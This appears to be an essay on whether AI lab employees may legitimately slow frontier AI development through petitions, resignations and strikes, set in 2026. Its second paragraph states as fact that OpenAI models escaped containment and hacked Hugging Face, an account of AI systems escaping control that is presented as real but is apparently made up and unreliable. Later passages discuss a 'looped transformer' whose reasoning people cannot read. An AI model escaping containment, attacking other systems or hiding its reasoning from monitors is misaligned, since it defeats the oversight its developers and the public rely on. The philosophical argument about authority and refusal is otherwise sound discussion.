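# May AI Lab Employees Rightly Decide the Pace of AI Development?

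## What can lab employees decide, and what would make it legitimate?

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the most capable AI systems improve and reach the public. A few frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train these systems and largely set the pace. Their executives decide how much computing power to buy, which research to fund and when to release models. In 2026 many of the labs' employees concluded that the pace was too fast, and some began to ask whether they could slow it themselves.

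In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Irish Times reported that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss what to do. Also in July, lab employees petitioned the US government for regulation in a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Washenko (2026) put the number of signatories at a thousand, and Fortune (2026) later put it at more than 1,300. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly, and workers at several labs pressed their executives for a pause.

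The executives agreed at least in part. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told his staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. So at these two companies, much of the dispute was about who may bring about a slowdown. Nobody elected the researchers or the executives, yet both groups make choices that affect people outside the labs. May a small technical workforce rightly constrain a technology that affects everyone?

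The employees in question are the researchers and engineers who design the models, run the training and work out what went wrong when training fails. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, calls them "AI workers" and deliberately excludes the people who label data, moderate content and maintain platforms, while acknowledging that AI depends on their labour too.

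Lab employees' power comes from their scarcity. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a study of earlier campaigns, uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield found that AI researchers had a lot of it because the labs wanted more of them than existed. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the labs' competition for the most sought-after researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. The investor's anecdote and the pay packages are decent evidence that the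 labs believe they need these people badly, but weaker evidence of how long a lab could manage without them.

### Five open acts

Employees who want a slower pace can act openly in five ways. In rising order of force:

1. They can give internal advice, as the staff did who urged their executives to pause after Coxon left.
2. They can sign a public petition, as the signatories of Pacing the Frontier did.
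3. They can resign. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind over its military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.
4. They can stay in the job and refuse a task. DeepMind staff in London want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.
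5. They can refuse collectively, which means jointly withholding work in order to change or stop a project. DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant.

An employee could also slow a project covertly, for instance by reporting that an experiment is on track while letting it fall behind. This deceives colleagues and managers and gives them no chance to respond. It needs a different kind of defence from anything on the list.

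The list is ordered by how much each act leaves for others to decide. Advising and resigning leave the most, because the decision stays with the company. Alex Turner did both, by his account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He fought Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside and took his case to senior management, including at a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner left.

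Petitions sometimes do better. In April 2018, as Belfield recounts, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Curi reports a similar case from 2026, in which OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson attributes the company's positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources add that executives were also adapting to a political backlash, so it is unclear how much the staff contributed. Even if the employees are right about their influence, persuading the people who decide is different from making the decision.

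When an employee resigns, the company can hire a replacement. The Brookings author concedes that others take the places of those who leave, often with similar ideas. When one engineer refuses a task, a manager can give it to another.

Collective refusal stops the work, whether or not any manager agrees, if enough employees take part and the company cannot replace them. Of the things employees can do openly, only this comes close to deciding the pace. They can slow development but cannot speed it up, because executives control the budgets for chips and training runs. A refusal at one lab also affects only what that lab builds. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests a joint refusal by staff at two labs, but acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead. To decide the pace of the whole field, employees would have to refuse at most of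 the leading companies at once.

No such strike had happened by the end of 2026. Liguori thinks a strike by the people who maintain the big AI systems would be very hard for the companies to bear, but she told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that she was not claiming one was close. Whether such a strike would be legitimate is worth settling before anyone tries it, and there may be little time. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems that do AI research could start to make these employees obsolete as early as 2027, and employees who lost their jobs would also lose their leverage.

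### A right, as distinct from power, law or wisdom

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others must live with. People often use the word more loosely, to praise a decision they like or describe one the public accepts. These looser uses cause some confusion in arguments about the labs.

Power is easily mistaken for legitimacy. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recalls, and he came back. The Brookings piece rightly cites the episode as proof of what AI talent can do, since the staff overturned a decision by the body formally responsible for overseeing the chief executive. Whether they had any right to do so is a separate question, and a person's answer should not depend on whether they were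 glad to see Altman return. The episode also casts doubt on the assumption that employee power always favours caution, because several of the company's most safety-minded employees appear not to have signed.

Legality is more closely related to legitimacy, because law is one of the main ways a society assigns the right to decide, but the two are still different. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management maintains that staff may bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. That is a claim about employment law, and a tribunal could settle it. Whichever way it ruled, people could still disagree about whether the staff are morally entitled to refuse the work, and whether 1,200 people in London should determine what the British or American armed forces may buy.

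Being right about the best pace of AI development does not by itself entitle anyone to impose it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Even if he is correct and a slowdown is the wisest course, that does not entitle him, his colleagues or any other particular group to impose one. Similarly, a driver who knows that the council has set the wrong speed limit on her street still may not change the signs, and the council may be entitled to set that limit even if it is foolish. People want a notion of legitimacy because they disagree about what is wise and need some way to live with decisions they think mistaken. If being right were enough, each side would claim to be right and the disagreement would remain unsettled.

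### Permission and authority

An employee who says "no" may be relying on permission, the freedom to do or not do something oneself, or on authority, the right to settle a matter for others. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld drew a version of this distinction in 1913, between a "privilege", the absence of any duty to act otherwise, and a "power", the ability to change what other people owe.

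Suppose five friends share a house and a car, and only one of them, Ana, can drive. On Saturday the others want to go to the coast, but Ana thinks the road is icy and refuses to take them. She has permission to refuse, and needs neither a vote nor expertise on ice to do so. The others may grumble, but they can't complain that she has taken power that isn't hers. But if she announces that nobody is going to the coast, and hides the keys so that a visiting cousin can't drive them either, she is claiming authority, and the others can fairly ask who put her in charge.

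If there is no cousin and no bus, Ana's plain refusal keeps everybody at home. She has claimed no authority, but the effect is the same as if she had it. This complication matters for the labs.

The DeepMind staff's demands, as Computer Weekly lists them, include both kinds of right. The individual right to refuse a project on moral grounds is a permission that leaves Google free to do the project with someone else. The staff also want to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of Google's AI, which would settle the matter for Google, its customers and any colleague who thinks the contracts are fine. Their demand for an independent ethics oversight body would give some of the authority to a third party. Someone could consistently support the right to refuse and oppose the other two demands.

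When employees whom nobody can replace refuse collectively, they raise the problem in Ana's case on a larger scale. Each researcher uses only a permission to refuse, but their combined refusals come close to an exercise of authority. On one view, if each may refuse, all may, and the company is responsible for the size of the effect because it depended on so few people. On another view, a group that coordinates to close off an option for everyone else is acting as a policy-maker and owes the kind of justification that policy-makers owe. How much employees must show depends heavily on which view is correct, because philosophers' standards for authority are far more demanding than those for one person's refusal to take part.

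### Four tests for authority

There is no agreed theory of what gives someone authority, but each of the rival theories suggests a question to ask anyone who claims to decide the pace of AI for others. Four of these questions recur often enough to serve as tests: who gave them the power (authorisation), who can overrule or remove them (accountability), whether their decisions are better than the alternative (competence), and whether the people affected are heard (affected interests).

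Authorisation has its roots in consent. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can be subjected to another's political power without agreeing to it. Taken literally, this condition is very hard to meet, since hardly anyone has ever agreed to the government they live under. Democratic theorists offer a substitute for individual consent, in which citizens who disagree each get an equal vote and the winners hold office for a term and within limits. On either version, good results do not create a right to govern, just as a cleaner who enters a stranger's house uninvited and does excellent work has no right to be paid.

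Employees who claimed authority over the pace would need to show who granted it, and the obvious candidate is a staff vote. In the spring of 2026, 98% of the members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise" (quoted in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*). Both can be true, because only existing union members voted. By December Steinhorn was describing a coming election among all 1,200 employees of the London office. Even if the union won that election by a wide margin, its mandate would come only from those 1,200 people. For authority over the pace itself, employees would need a grant from a public source, such as a statute that let a lab's staff halt a training run they judged dangerous.

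Accountability concerns what happens after the decision. "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, examines bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for billions of people who never voted for them. No world electorate exists to authorise such bodies, so Buchanan and Keohane looked for other things that could support a right to rule, including accountability. On their account, accountability requires standards that the decision-makers must meet, information that lets others see whether they have met them, and some way for those others to impose a penalty. Outsiders must also be able to contest the standards and who gets to apply them, so an institution can fail even if it answers scrupulously to its own funders.

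Lab employees do answer to their employer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It attributed the dismissals to breaches of its policies on sensitive information and denied that they were linked to raising safety concerns, according to the company statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and OpenAI itself set the standard, conducted the investigation and imposed the penalty. Dismissal is a real check on employees, but the company controls it, and it weakens as an employee becomes harder to replace.

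If employees set the pace, the public would need a way to check their power that did not depend on their employer. This is hard to arrange because courts can strike down a regulator's order but generally do not force people to keep working at a job. Overruling a refusal to work would probably depend on commitments the employees had made in advance. They would publish their reasons and their conditions for returning, and promise to accept an outside body's finding that the company had met those conditions. This would give them a decent answer to the question of who can overrule them, which they would mostly lack if they kept their reasons private and the end date open.

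Employees look strongest, at first sight, on the test of competence, and the best-known account behind that test comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes authority as a service to the people under it. Someone who needs two medicines and wants to avoid a dangerous interaction will usually do better to follow a pharmacist's instructions than to work it out from the leaflets. For Raz, this is the normal way to justify authority. A person has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. She must then actually follow them, because she loses the benefit if she weighs each instruction against her own reading of the leaflets. Raz later added that superior judgement gives nobody authority over matters where deciding for oneself is more important than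 deciding well.

For lab employees, meeting this test takes more than knowing a lot about AI. They would have to show that patients waiting for a drug, workers afraid for their jobs, governments that fear falling behind China and others would do better, by their own reasons, if they accepted the pace the employees set. The Brookings author, an investor, makes part of the case by observing that technical staff are closest to the technology, know which fixes might help and which would backfire, and have less incentive than executives to maximise the share price at all costs. But these are one person's observations, and they concern how to make systems safe much more than how fast the world should want them. On Raz's account, authority can vary by person and by subject, so researchers might have authority on whether a containment system is good enough but none on how much danger a cure is worth.

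Buchanan and Keohane also consider results, using a test they call comparative benefit. An institution's claim to rule weakens if a feasible alternative would do the job significantly better, provided that the alternative meets basic moral standards and people could switch to it without excessive burden. This test compares institutions with each other, whereas the earlier one compared following a directive with judging for oneself. Employees would have to do better than whoever else might realistically set the pace, so an impressive record would prove little without that comparison.

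The test of affected interests has the longest history. Medieval lawyers took from Roman law the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Robert Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970) gave it a modern form, in which everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until they know the options and which one will be chosen, so the only safe rule would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. Most people find that unworkable, but a defender of the principle can retreat to a weaker version that requires a hearing for those who bear the consequences, though not necessarily a vote.

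With AI the sweeping version is less absurd than usual, because if Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near correct, the risk falls on everybody, and so would the loss if a pause held back something valuable. To meet even the weaker version, employees would need to find out what people outside the labs want, including people whom a delay would hurt. The Brookings author suggests that staff could insist on consultation with affected parties. Employees would also have to be frank about their own stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, which gives any employee who holds stock a reason to want speed, while the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research gives the same employee a reason to want delay. It is not obvious which reason is stronger for a given person. The employees speaking would also be only part of the workforce, since Reis's definition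 leaves out the data labellers and moderators, who work on the same systems with far less leverage.

A claimant can pass some of these tests and fail others. Central bank governors set interest rates without being elected, and their defence rests on competence and a statute. A newly elected minister has authorisation but may know nothing about the department. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim is stronger the more of their criteria it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them. A strict follower of Locke would reply that no amount of skill or good conduct makes up for a lack of consent. Anyone who is sure that employees have a right to set the pace, or that they have none, has probably taken a side in that dispute, perhaps without realising it.

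### Ideal and feasible standards

Whether employees can legitimately set the pace of AI also depends on the standard used to judge them. Ideally, the pace would belong to a body that the world's people had authorised and could dismiss, that understood the technology, and that had heard from everyone with something at stake. Employees fall far short of this, and so does everyone else. The ideal shows what would count as an improvement, but it is nearly useless for choosing between actual claimants. Using it that way also favours the people who set the pace today, if they can carry on without meeting the ideal while employees must meet it before acting.

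Under a comparative standard, the employees' claim to decide is judged against the claims of others who could actually do so: executives and their investors, a regulator with its current powers, or a legislature on the timetable it can manage. In late 2026, these alternatives were unimpressive. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill under which the US government could stop a training run only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and any stop order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, objects that a handful of people at one company, one cabinet secretary and one judge should not be deciding whether to gamble with everyone's lives. Employees could cite this objection in support of their own claim, but critics could also apply it to them, since a few hundred irreplaceable researchers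 are a handful of people too.

The comparative standard is easy to abuse, because people can choose a comparison that makes them look good. Almost any group looks fit to decide next to a reckless chief executive. Even if executives have no right to set the pace, employees may have none either, in which case they could claim at most that their deciding would be the less bad of two unauthorised options. The comparison also depends heavily on which alternatives are feasible, and by when. A law that cannot be passed this month may pass in a year, and employees who had defended a slowdown as the best option until then would need a new defence.

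## Does the right to refuse work extend to stopping a project together?

An employee who only wants to stop taking part in AI development doesn't need authority over anyone else. She needs permission, and the usual case for it rests on conscience. The version that ends in collective refusal goes like this:

1. Nobody owes an employer labour without limit.
2. Someone who knowingly helps to impose a grave risk on other people is partly responsible for it.
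3. So each employee who believes the work imposes such a risk may withdraw from it.
4. What each employee may do alone, all of them may do together.

The first three steps are fairly secure, although the second is more problematic than it looks. Any argument for a strike over the pace of AI depends mostly on the fourth, which is false as a general rule.

### Leaving on grounds of conscience

Jacob Coxon acted on the first three steps on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and he specialised in the stage of training at which a model absorbs huge amounts of data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he left the AI industry as well as his job, and called on other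 staff to rethink their work. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The money he gave up is useful evidence that he was sincere, though it has no bearing on whether he is right about the risk.

Step one needs little defence. An employment contract covers certain work, only while both sides choose to continue it, and courts rarely force anyone to continue. The limits concern timing, so an anaesthetist may resign, but not halfway through an operation. Similarly, an engineer who is containing an escaped model should probably finish before leaving.

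One objection to step two is that a single person's contribution made no difference. Christopher Kutz addresses this in *Complicity* (2000) with the example of the 1945 bombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome, but Kutz holds every crew member accountable because each intentionally joined in what they did together. On this view, Coxon shared responsibility for Anthropic's models even if the company would have trained them on the same schedule without him.

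A related excuse is that someone worse would do the job instead. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George objects to the work, but if he declines, a more zealous man will take the job. Anyone who judges actions only by their outcomes should tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice overlooked each person's special responsibility for their own actions. In a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Coxon attributes much the same reasoning to Anthropic. He says its people understand the stakes but believe they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly.

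Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning, stayed at Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has also stayed, though he puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. This doesn't refute step two, because people who work on safety can reply that they are reducing the risk. Coxon, whose work made models more capable, could less easily say this. Hubinger also thinks the risk from present models is low, and worries about what recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable ones) will lead to. If he is right, it is hard to say when ordinary work in a lab starts contributing to a grave risk. A researcher who thinks that point has already come may still withdraw, but she should be slower to condemn colleagues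 who think it comes later.

### What a profession demands

In 1985 the US government recruited the computer scientist David Parnas to a panel on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. The work paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had advised the Navy on software for years and did not object to defence work as such. He resigned in June, enclosing short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the system. Its software would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to defeat it, and engineers could never test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

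Two years later, in "SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility", Parnas explained why he thought his profession obliged him to leave. He argued that a professional is responsible for his own actions, even when following orders. He must ask whether the task benefits society, and he must solve the real problem rather than just satisfy his supervisor in the short term. None of the scientists Parnas had asked for comments disputed his technical conclusions, but they defended the programme because the money would advance computer science.

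Parnas's objection fell within his own field. Coxon's does so in part, since Hubinger concedes that Anthropic has no plan for how to align superintelligent systems, that is, how to make them pursue what people intend. But Coxon also objects to the race between the companies, and an expert on training models has no obvious professional standing on whether countries or companies should race.

Professional codes of ethics support Parnas on the duty to speak. Under the code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers, members must put public safety first. If managers overrule an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life, she must notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. If her employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, she must withdraw from the project. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (2018) requires computing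 professionals to report signs of risks that might cause harm. If their organisation's leaders do nothing, they may have to go outside it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, described a similar duty when he told The Standard, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct."

Neither code gives engineers a right to halt a project for everyone. For years the engineers' society even forbade its members to join strikes, picket lines or other collective coercive action, though it has since dropped that rule. The codes also constrain the labs only weakly, because the labs can hire researchers who belong to neither body. They still give a fair idea of a responsible engineer's duty to the public, which is to warn it and, in bad enough cases, to leave.

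### From each to all

Any petrol station may raise its prices. But if every station in a town agrees to raise them together, the owners are running a cartel, and motorists can no longer go to a cheaper station nearby. So even if each person may do something alone, it doesn't follow that they may all agree to do it together, because agreement can change how the act affects other people.

Suppose a hundred researchers at one lab read Coxon's post and each decides separately to resign. The lab's next model comes out a year late. People who wanted it have lost something, but it is hard to name anyone who has wronged them. Now suppose the same hundred agree to stop work, keep their jobs and return when the lab cancels the model. The delay may be the same, but the strikers are trying to stop the model. If the lab quickly found a hundred equally good replacements, the strike would have failed, whereas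 the researchers who resigned would still have avoided helping to build the model.

Conscience can explain why a researcher should not have to build the model. But the strikers want nobody to build it, which affects colleagues who disagree, customers, and anyone the model might have helped. These people can reasonably ask for a justification beyond the strikers' own integrity.

A defender of step four can reasonably reply that someone who helps dig a pit across a footpath ought to fill it in, or at least warn people, rather than just stop digging. If Kutz is right about shared responsibility, a researcher who has already made dangerous systems more capable may likewise owe the public some effort to stop what he helped start, and a joint refusal might be the only effort with a chance of working. But this argument is about preventing harm rather than the right to refuse work, and it depends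 on the systems being dangerous. Colleagues who think the systems are safe will say that he is just obstructing the project.

Joint action can also protect individuals who refuse work. JS Tan, co-author of a history of the tech workers' movement, told Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that technology executives gave in to early campaigns such as the one against Project Maven, then tired of hearing how to run their businesses and began to retaliate against staff who wrote open letters or walked out. A right to refuse gives engineers little protection if managers can safely punish them for using it. This is a good reason for colleagues to stop work until the company reinstates someone it dismissed for refusing a task, but a much weaker reason for a joint veto over what the company makes.

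British law once adopted something close to step four. Prosecutors had used conspiracy law against strikers, and in 1875 Parliament provided that people acting together in a trade dispute committed no criminal conspiracy if the same act by one person would not be a crime. But the same statute made it an offence to break an employment contract, alone or with others, wilfully and maliciously and knowing that this would probably endanger life. Britain still has a version of that offence.

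### Doctors and air traffic controllers

Any American air traffic controller may resign, but federal law forbids government employees to strike. When nearly 13,000 controllers struck in August 1981 for higher pay and a shorter week, President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and dismissed the more than 11,000 who stayed out. The International Labour Organization's committee on union rights generally defends strikes. But it accepts that governments may ban them in services whose interruption would endanger life, safety or health, including hospitals and air traffic control, and it expects those governments to offer workers a substitute, such as impartial arbitration. Doctors do strike in many countries, usually while keeping emergency care going.

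By this standard, some refusals at a lab are much easier to defend than others. Doctors and air traffic controllers who strike take away a service that patients and passengers already depend on. Researchers who decline to train a more capable model withhold an improvement that nobody has yet. Someone whose illness a better model would have helped to cure may suffer a real loss, but she has no claim on those researchers like a patient's claim on her surgeon. Staff who keep existing models secure, or monitor them for misbehaviour, are more like the controllers. The strike by maintenance staff that Sofia Liguori imagined would hurt the companies soonest, but it would be the hardest to justify, because it could leave systems that people rely on unsafe. Employees who strike over the pace of development should exempt that work, as doctors exempt emergencies.

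The comparison with doctors supports the employees' case less when it comes to duration. A doctors' strike tends to last days, while a refusal to work until AI is safe could last years, and outsiders would lose more the longer it went on.

### What strikers claim beyond the right to quit

In "Quitting Work but Not the Job" (2016), the political theorist Alex Gourevitch points out that it is odd for a striker to stop working yet insist that the job is still hers and that nobody else should take it. A plumber who walks out of a half-finished bathroom can't normally object when the owner calls another plumber. So the right to strike needs its own defence, because it interferes with the employer's freedom to hire and other workers' freedom to accept the job.

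Gourevitch bases the right to strike on the position of wage workers. Most own too little to live without a job, so they must work for some employer, though no law tells them which. On the job they must follow a manager's orders, because no contract can spell out everything in advance. Quitting mostly lets them swap one boss for another, whereas a strike lets them contest the terms while keeping the job. In "The Right to Strike: A Radical View" (2018), Gourevitch goes further and treats the right to strike as a right to resist oppression, strong enough to justify some coercive tactics that would normally violate the owner's rights, such as occupying a factory.

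Gourevitch's argument fits frontier researchers awkwardly because it mainly concerns workers whom an employer can easily replace and who can't afford to leave. Some frontier researchers could live for decades on a year's pay. Parts of the argument still apply, because managers choose the projects, confidentiality agreements limit what staff may reveal, and unvested shares make leaving expensive. A researcher on a work visa may also have to leave the country if she resigns.

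Gourevitch's argument concerns a boss's power over workers. It might well entitle researchers to a say in what they build. But a patient in Lagos who hopes that faster AI will produce a treatment is not oppressing anyone at Anthropic, and she could accept everything Gourevitch writes and still see no reason why she should live with the strikers' choice.

### Working conditions and public policy

Many legal systems protect strikes over pay and working conditions but not political strikes, which target public policy. Part of the reason is that labour law exempts strikers from rules that bind everyone else, including some on breach of contract and competition. Legislators granted this privilege because a single worker usually bargains from weakness, which is little reason to favour workers in a dispute over foreign policy. An employer also can't settle a political strike by giving in if only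 the government can meet the demand. And citizens have other ways to influence governments, though people dispute whether these are good enough in the case of AI.

Countries differ on whether workers may strike for political ends. German lawyers have traditionally held that strikes are lawful only in pursuit of a collective agreement, which rules out political ones. Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the general criminal ban on political strikes in 1974. In the United States, federal law protects "concerted activities" for workers' "mutual aid or protection". The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this covered a union newsletter criticising a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, but added that at some point the connection with workers' interests becomes too thin. Because the case concerned distributing a newsletter, it offers limited support for stopping work.

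A British case from 1977 is closer to the labs' situation. BBC staff planned to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup Final from reaching South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so their union had no immunity. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become a trade dispute if the staff had first asked for a term in their contracts excusing them from such broadcasts. DeepMind's London staff want an individual right to refuse, which would be much like that term. Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a trade dispute, which must now relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as working conditions.

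A strike over the pace of AI development could be about working conditions or political, depending on the demand. Researchers who strike because their company plans to automate their jobs are striking over working conditions. If they strike to make Congress pass a law, the strike is political. A strike to make the company itself pause a training run is harder to classify. The company can grant that demand, which is unusual for a political strike. But the demand concerns what the company makes, which managements generally regard as theirs to decide, and the strikers' main reason would be a danger to the public.

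Workers' statements often combine a refusal to do certain work with a demand that others stop it too, without distinguishing the two. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), a group of worker organisations, including the Alphabet Workers Union and No Tech for Apartheid, declared that they would "not stand for our labor being used for mass surveillance, or for war". They also called on people in the tech industry to press Congress for a ban on AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The refusal is a claim of conscience about the signatories' own work, while the ban would bind companies whose staff never signed. Both may be good ideas, but a person's right to withhold her labour supports only the refusal.

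A strike isn't wrong just because the law doesn't protect it. In the early 1970s a building workers' union in Sydney, the Builders Labourers' Federation, refused to work on developments that would have destroyed parkland and historic buildings. These "green bans" had nothing to do with wages. The union generally acted only after local residents had asked it to and shown their support at a public meeting. The builders could therefore cite a request from people who would have to live with the result, which workers who appeal only to conscience can't do.

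### Alexander's proposal

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed that safety-conscious employees organise instead of resigning. He doesn't expect them to form officially recognised majority unions, which can compel a company to bargain but face tighter limits on campaigning over general causes. Under American law two employees acting together can already qualify for protection. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile, and the company could not lawfully dismiss them just for belonging or for planning demands together. (American labour law does exclude supervisors, so some senior researchers might have no such protection.)

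One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, was already at work. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She acknowledged that staff might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The Irish Times quotes the Coalition as seeking "stronger safeguards" and wanting to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Alexander says the Coalition supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise. By its own account, it wants to enforce promises, which is a much more modest aim than setting the pace of AI development.

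Alexander's list of demands is more ambitious, and the items on it need different justifications.

| Demand | Link to working conditions | What could entitle staff to make it |
|---|---|---|
| No dismissals on false pretences | Direct | Ordinary fairness at work |
| Outside evaluators with employee-level access, by a fixed date | Some, since audits affect how staff work | The company's own promise |
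| Disclosure of how the company allocates computing power, and of what outsiders need to measure recursive self-improvement | Some, since automation threatens researchers' jobs | Their stake in their jobs, and the public's need to know |
| No move to a model design that is harder to monitor | Weak | The danger to people outside the company |

The last demand comes from Alexander's main example, a hypothetical in which OpenAI's leaders order a switch to a "looped transformer". Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people and other programs can check for signs of trouble. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the reasoning can happen inside the network, where people can't read it directly. Organised staff refuse to make the switch, and Sam Altman replies that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI doesn't. The organisers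 then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they would, neither company needs to fear that the other will build it first. Alexander hopes such a deal could give the rest of the industry a standard, or give a government the beginnings of a pause agreement.

Alexander acknowledges that such strikes would have little legal protection. Staff who strike over something unconnected with their working conditions can lose their jobs for it, and even in a protected strike a company may hire replacements and keep them on afterwards. Arguing that the end of the world would be bad for working conditions probably wouldn't help, because on Alexander's reading the law counts a general catastrophe only if it would harm working conditions more than it harmed everything else. The deal between the two labs' staff may also be close to illegal, especially if it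 looks like an arrangement between the two chief executives. American competition law has exempted unions since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), but only while they pursue their own interests and don't combine with businesses. If Altman and Dario Amodei quietly welcomed the strikes, a court might see two competitors using their staff to make an agreement they could not legally make themselves.

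None of this worries Alexander much, because good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and no lab wants to lose dozens of them at once. He would even welcome cases on the edge of the law, partly because artificial general intelligence might arrive, on his timeline, before the litigation ends. That may be shrewd, but it counts against the strikers' right to decide, because they would be relying on getting their way before anyone could overrule them.

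### What leverage leaves out

Wiblin also argues from leverage, saying that companies listen to internal critics because they fear staff will decide they work for the bad guys. That is probably true, but the same leverage would help staff with terrible demands nearly as much. A dozen star researchers who wanted to abolish the safety team could also threaten to walk out. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of threat in 2023 to bring Altman back. Leverage can explain why a company gives in, but to show that it ought to, employees also need an entitlement.

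A promise by the lab is the easiest further justification to add. If a lab has publicly committed to admitting outside evaluators, and perhaps recruited people with such commitments, it can hardly complain that staff are imposing someone else's policy when they insist on a date for letting evaluators in. That justification covers most of what the Coalition says it wants. But it extends only to what the lab promised, so a commitment to admit evaluators gives employees no say over model design.

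A group of current and former lab employees made another argument in their 2024 "right to warn" letter, quoted in VentureBeat. So long as there is no effective government oversight of the companies, they wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". This strongly supports letting staff disclose risks and demand answers, because the public can't scrutinise risks it doesn't know about. It gives much weaker support for letting staff decide what the companies do about those risks. The argument would also no longer apply once a competent regulator could hold the companies accountable.

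To justify jointly refusing to work on the looped transformer, employees would need to appeal to the prevention of harm. People may interfere with others, even by force, to stop them from exposing third parties to serious danger, but only if the danger is real, the interference is proportionate, and nothing gentler is likely to work. Withholding labour is among the mildest forms of interference. A joint refusal to make models harder to monitor meets these conditions fairly well, because it is narrow, it leaves the labs free to build other designs, and it concerns a danger close to the researchers' daily work. A refusal to make models more capable at all would impose far greater losses on outsiders, so justifying it would require a greater danger and better evidence of that danger.

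Coxon called the AI companies' race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Employees who planned a halt in an encrypted group chat would face much the same objection, unless they gave reasons that people outside the chat could check.

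## Does technical knowledge give employees a right to decide?

Outsiders often can't check employees' reasons, because the evidence is on the company's servers. Employees could argue that this is why they should decide. They see failures first and understand them best, because they built the systems and can read the logs. Everyone else learns late, from a company with reasons to play the failure down. If somebody has to choose within days whether to continue a training run, waiting until the public is informed is in effect a decision to continue. On this argument, employees needn't be wiser than other people, as long as they know what is happening in time to act on it.

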